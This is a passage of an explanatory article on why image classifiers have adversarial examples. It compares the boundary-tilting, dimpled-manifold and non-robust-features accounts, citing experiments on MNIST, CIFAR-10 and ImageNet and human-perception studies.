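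The boundary tilts along directions in which the training images hardly vary. Tilting it this way barely reduces accuracy and may fit a few more training images. In the experiments, a strong penalty on complexity brought the classifier close to the nearest-centroid one, while a weak penalty let it tilt and brought the adversarial examples closer to the original images. A deep network has no single tilt angle, so the formula illustrates what can happen in one but doesn't predict how far an attack must move an image.

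### Directions that lead away from the data

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell model each class's images as a low-dimensional surface. Their ideal decision boundary consists of the points equally far from the surfaces of two classes. An attack that only just reached this boundary would produce an image as close to the nearest image of another class as to the nearest image of its original class. If distance matched how different images look to people, they would find this image ambiguous.

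Ordinary training checks labels only on the surfaces, so the actual decision boundary can lie close to them. Moving an image across the boundary there adds a pattern that belongs to no class, and moving it further adds more of that pattern.

Adversarial training checks labels within a ball around each training image, but the balls leave most of the neighbourhood uncovered. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell considered a flat surface of $k$ dimensions in a space of $d$, with training points on a grid just dense enough for the balls to cover the surface. They compared the balls with the tube around the surface, which contains every point within one ball's radius of it. The balls fill at most this fraction of the tube:

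$$\frac{V_d}{V_{d-k}}\cdot\frac{k^{k/2}}{2^k}.$$

Here $V_m$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $m$ dimensions. For a 10-dimensional surface in the CIFAR-10 space, the fraction is about four parts in a trillion, even though the balls cover every point of the surface.

This leaves plenty of room for adversarial examples, but it doesn't show that a trained network has them there. The argument allows the network to behave arbitrarily outside the balls, but the adversarially trained ResNet-50 also resisted many attacks on test images, which it hadn't trained on. To the extent that training makes the network classify correctly throughout the tube, an attack has to move the image toward another class's surface, where people would see the change.

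### The dimpled manifold

In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel describe how a boundary might end up so close to the data. Early in training, the boundary moves toward the surface that contains all the images and settles along it, which they call clinging. Later it forms shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side. The vast half-spaces above and below the surface contain "pseudo-images", which the network assigns to a class they don't resemble. In this version of the broad-region hypothesis, an attack on a naturally trained network moves an image into a large region, but away from real images.

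They observed both phases in networks with two or three inputs. In a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, they could measure only the average distance from test images to the boundary, which fell during the first few passes through the training data and then fluctuated. This fits the model, but a short distance does not show that the boundary runs along the surface.

To find out which way attacks go, Shamir and colleagues approximated the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a short list of numbers and rebuilds it. Slightly varying those numbers gives the directions that lie within the surface. The researchers split each attack into a part within the surface and a part perpendicular to it, and ran other attacks confined to one set of directions or the other. The table lists their averages alongside the values expected from chance and from a flat boundary.

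| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions of the surface | 16 | 128 | 3,584 |
| Share of the attack's length within the surface | 27% | 18% | 18% |
| Same share for a random direction | 14% | 20% | 15% |
| Attack distance, unrestricted | 1.01 | 0.30 | 0.149 |
| Attack distance, perpendicular to the surface | 1.05 | 0.305 | 0.152 |
| Attack distance, within the surface | 3.68 | 1.87 | 0.849 |
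| Within the surface, if the boundary were flat | 3.7 | 1.7 | 0.82 |
| Within a random subspace of the same size | 7.1 | 1.5 | 0.97 |

The attacks are nearly perpendicular to the surface, but so is almost any direction in a space with so many dimensions. They are closer to perpendicular than a random direction only on CIFAR-10, and then only slightly. On MNIST, they point more along the surface than a random direction does.

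Attacks within the surface have to go four to six times as far. A flat boundary at the measured angle would produce nearly the same distances, so these distances are not separate evidence of dimples. The square-root rule that Godfrey and colleagues confirmed for random subspaces gives distances of the same order for the last row. Confining an attack to a few dimensions makes it much harder, whether or not those dimensions contain the data.

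The approximation of the surface is also rough. On CIFAR-10, the rebuilt images were on average 7.88 away from the originals, 26 times the length of a typical attack. Shamir and colleagues also report a mean squared error that implies a distance of about 0.55, but even that is longer than a typical attack. They measured the surface's directions at the rebuilt image, and these may differ at the original.

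The images suggest more strongly than the distances that moving along the surface leads toward images people would relabel. On MNIST, the part of an attack within the surface darkened strokes of an 8 so that it began to look like a 2, and whitened the upper loop of another 8 to form a solid line like a 1. On CIFAR-10, it turned the grass under a plane blue, like the sea under a ship. The perpendicular part looked like noise around the object, but was almost entirely responsible for changing the label. On ImageNet, even attacks confined to the surface were mostly too small to change an image's appearance noticeably.

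A reader who knows the target class can easily see it in a faint, amplified pattern, and the researchers did not show the pictures to anyone who didn't know the class. They also trained the CIFAR-10 autoencoder only on planes and cars, so its surface can hardly contain much specific information about ships or birds. Some of the resemblance may therefore come from broad changes of colour and shape.

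In a 2021 video about *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Yannic Kilcher, who reviews machine-learning papers, disagreed with the model and proposed a "stretchy feature model" instead. Salvatore and colleagues object more generally to explanations that place adversarial examples off the data surface, because Stutz and colleagues also found some on it. Stutz and colleagues regard those as ordinary generalisation errors, which would mean the off-surface examples need a separate explanation.

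Paiton's group found fifty perpendicular directions around each CIFAR-10 image in which the boundary is near, which is also hard to explain with the dimpled-sheet model. In the simplest version of the model, each pair of classes has one short way across the boundary, up or down from the surface, so with ten classes there are nine ways out of the correct class. To be near in fifty perpendicular directions, the boundary must bend around the image more than the drawing of a dimpled sheet shows.

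### Why adversarial training changes the picture

According to Shamir and colleagues, adversarial training mainly deepens the dimples. The boundary moves farther away in directions perpendicular to the surface, while its distance along the surface stays about the same. The shortest route to the boundary then runs more along the surface, and the attack begins to resemble the target class. They suggest this explains what Tsipras and colleagues saw.

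A rough calculation shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose a locally flat boundary lies 1.87 away within the surface and 0.305 away perpendicular to it, as in the CIFAR-10 measurements. The shortest perturbation then has a component within the surface equal to about 16% of its length. If adversarial training moves the perpendicular crossing out to 1.2 and changes nothing else, that share rises to 54%. The shortest perturbation would then be about 1 long, which is typical of the adversarially trained ResNet-50.

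*The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) supports part of this account. Adversarial training with $\ell_2$ perturbations brought the network's gradients closer to the data surface on every task in the paper. Under ordinary training, the gradients became less aligned with the surface as the network fitted the labels more closely. Boundary tilting would also predict this decline, since fitting the last few training images tilts the boundary.

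### Fragile but useful features

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed a different reason why adversarial perturbations look like noise. They argued that images contain patterns that predict the class, even though people don't notice them and small perturbations can reverse them. A network trained only on unperturbed images uses these patterns because they help it classify such images. An attack that adds a cat's patterns to a picture of a dog therefore gives the picture real features of cats, but people still see a dog.

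Their main experiment trained a network on images that all looked mislabelled to people. They perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image until an existing network classified it as the next class on the list, then changed its label to match. A new network trained only on these images labelled 43.7% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. It must have learned something from the perturbations that also holds for real images.

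Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some perturbations carry no such information. His attack raised the wrong class's score in one ResNet-18 while keeping the labels of ten other ResNet-18s correct. It minimised

$$L(f, x, y_{\text{wrong}}) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x, y_{\text{correct}}),$$

where $L$ is the loss of a network on an image and a label, $f$ is the network under attack and the $f_i$ are the other ten. The second term discourages any pattern that networks in general associate with the wrong class. He then repeated the mislabelling experiment with an ordinary attack and with his own.

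| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Fools a newly trained network | Accuracy after training on perturbed images | Test images given the next class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, maximum norm | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, maximum norm | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, Euclidean | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, Euclidean | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

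The last two columns are for a new network trained only on perturbed images with shifted labels. With the ordinary attack, the network learned from both the hidden patterns and the visible objects, which point to different labels. With Nakkiran's attack, it learned almost entirely from the visible objects, so it gave most test images the next class on the list.

Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They saw the result as further evidence that such features are linked to transfer from one network to another, because the new network learned nothing from the perturbations that failed to transfer.

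The result weakens Goodfellow and colleagues' argument that adversarial examples that fool several networks suggest a broad shared region. Nakkiran's examples show that each network also has errors of its own. These errors could still form broad regions, because the input space has thousands of dimensions and two networks can each have a wide misclassified region that the other lacks.

Nakkiran's result is also awkward for the dimpled manifold model, which explains the original experiment by geometry alone. Under this model, the attack moves the images across the boundary, and a new network trained on the moved images learns nearly the same boundary as the old one. The argument should apply to any attack that crosses the boundary, including Nakkiran's, but the new network in his experiment learned a very different rule.

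Nakkiran also built a problem without fragile features. Every image is either almost all black or almost all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. Pixel values run from about −1 to 1, and a linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. A ResNet-18 trained on 10,000 of these images was robust after one pass through the data. Once it had trained long enough to fit 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, a perturbation of 0.01 per pixel changed its answer on almost every test image.

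To fit a white image mislabelled as black, the network must create a patch that it classifies as black among the white images. This is the closest these studies come to explaining how pockets form, although the shape and size of the patches were not measured. An attack that moves a white image into such a patch does not bring it closer to a black image in any way that people would recognise.

### What people see

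Salvatore and colleagues sampled images from perceptual manifolds, starting from random noise instead of a photograph. They compared samples for all ten CIFAR-10 classes from four networks, which withstood attacks on 0%, 43%, 60% and 71% of images.

For the first two networks, none of the samples was recognisable. The third produced a recognisable dog and horse, and the fourth a horse, a dog and a deer. All five came from the classes whose samples varied in the fewest directions. On ImageNet, samples from comparable classes showed textures and parts of objects. CLIP's samples looked like noise even for a phrase such as "a photo of a bedroom".

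They also measured how much of the samples' contrast was in coarse versus fine detail. In natural images, power falls roughly as the inverse square of spatial frequency, so coarse shapes dominate. Samples from naturally trained networks had equal power at all frequencies, like the noise they started from. Samples from robust networks came closer to natural images but didn't match them.

The samples from the naturally trained networks stayed close to the starting noise, so we can learn little from them about what lies deeper in the region. In the robust networks, the samples moved much further, but for most classes they still ended as unrecognisable images. Strong adversarial training therefore does not guarantee that a class's region consists mainly of images that people would put in that class.

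Results are more favourable when the attack starts from a photograph. In *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs* (2023), Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo asked people to categorise images altered by attacks on naturally trained and adversarially trained networks. Perturbations from the naturally trained networks hardly affected people's answers. Within the same small limits on length, perturbations from the adversarially trained networks changed the answers strongly and could steer people toward a category the experimenters had chosen in advance.

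Because the limits on length were the same, this experiment separates the effect of direction from that of distance, which the comparison of one ship with one horse could only suggest. It also shows that the boundaries of human categories are closer to ordinary photographs than researchers had assumed. Random noise and ordinary attacks had missed these boundaries because very few directions lead to them, which is also why random noise misses a network's boundary.

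Some attacks on robust networks therefore stop being adversarial in the original sense, because people change their answer too. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues estimated how often this happens. Their best CIFAR-10 network labelled 74% of images correctly when an attack could change each colour value by up to 8 steps, which allows a total change with an $\ell_2$ length of up to 1.74. In a small study, they showed people the attacked images that had fooled the network. They estimated human accuracy under such attacks would level off near 90%, because some images no longer fit their original labels.

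If people and the network fail on the same images, the attack may have changed what the picture shows in roughly ten of the network's 26 failures per hundred images. The usual robustness score counts these as mistakes. For a naturally trained network, which fails under far smaller perturbations, almost none of the failures would be of this kind.
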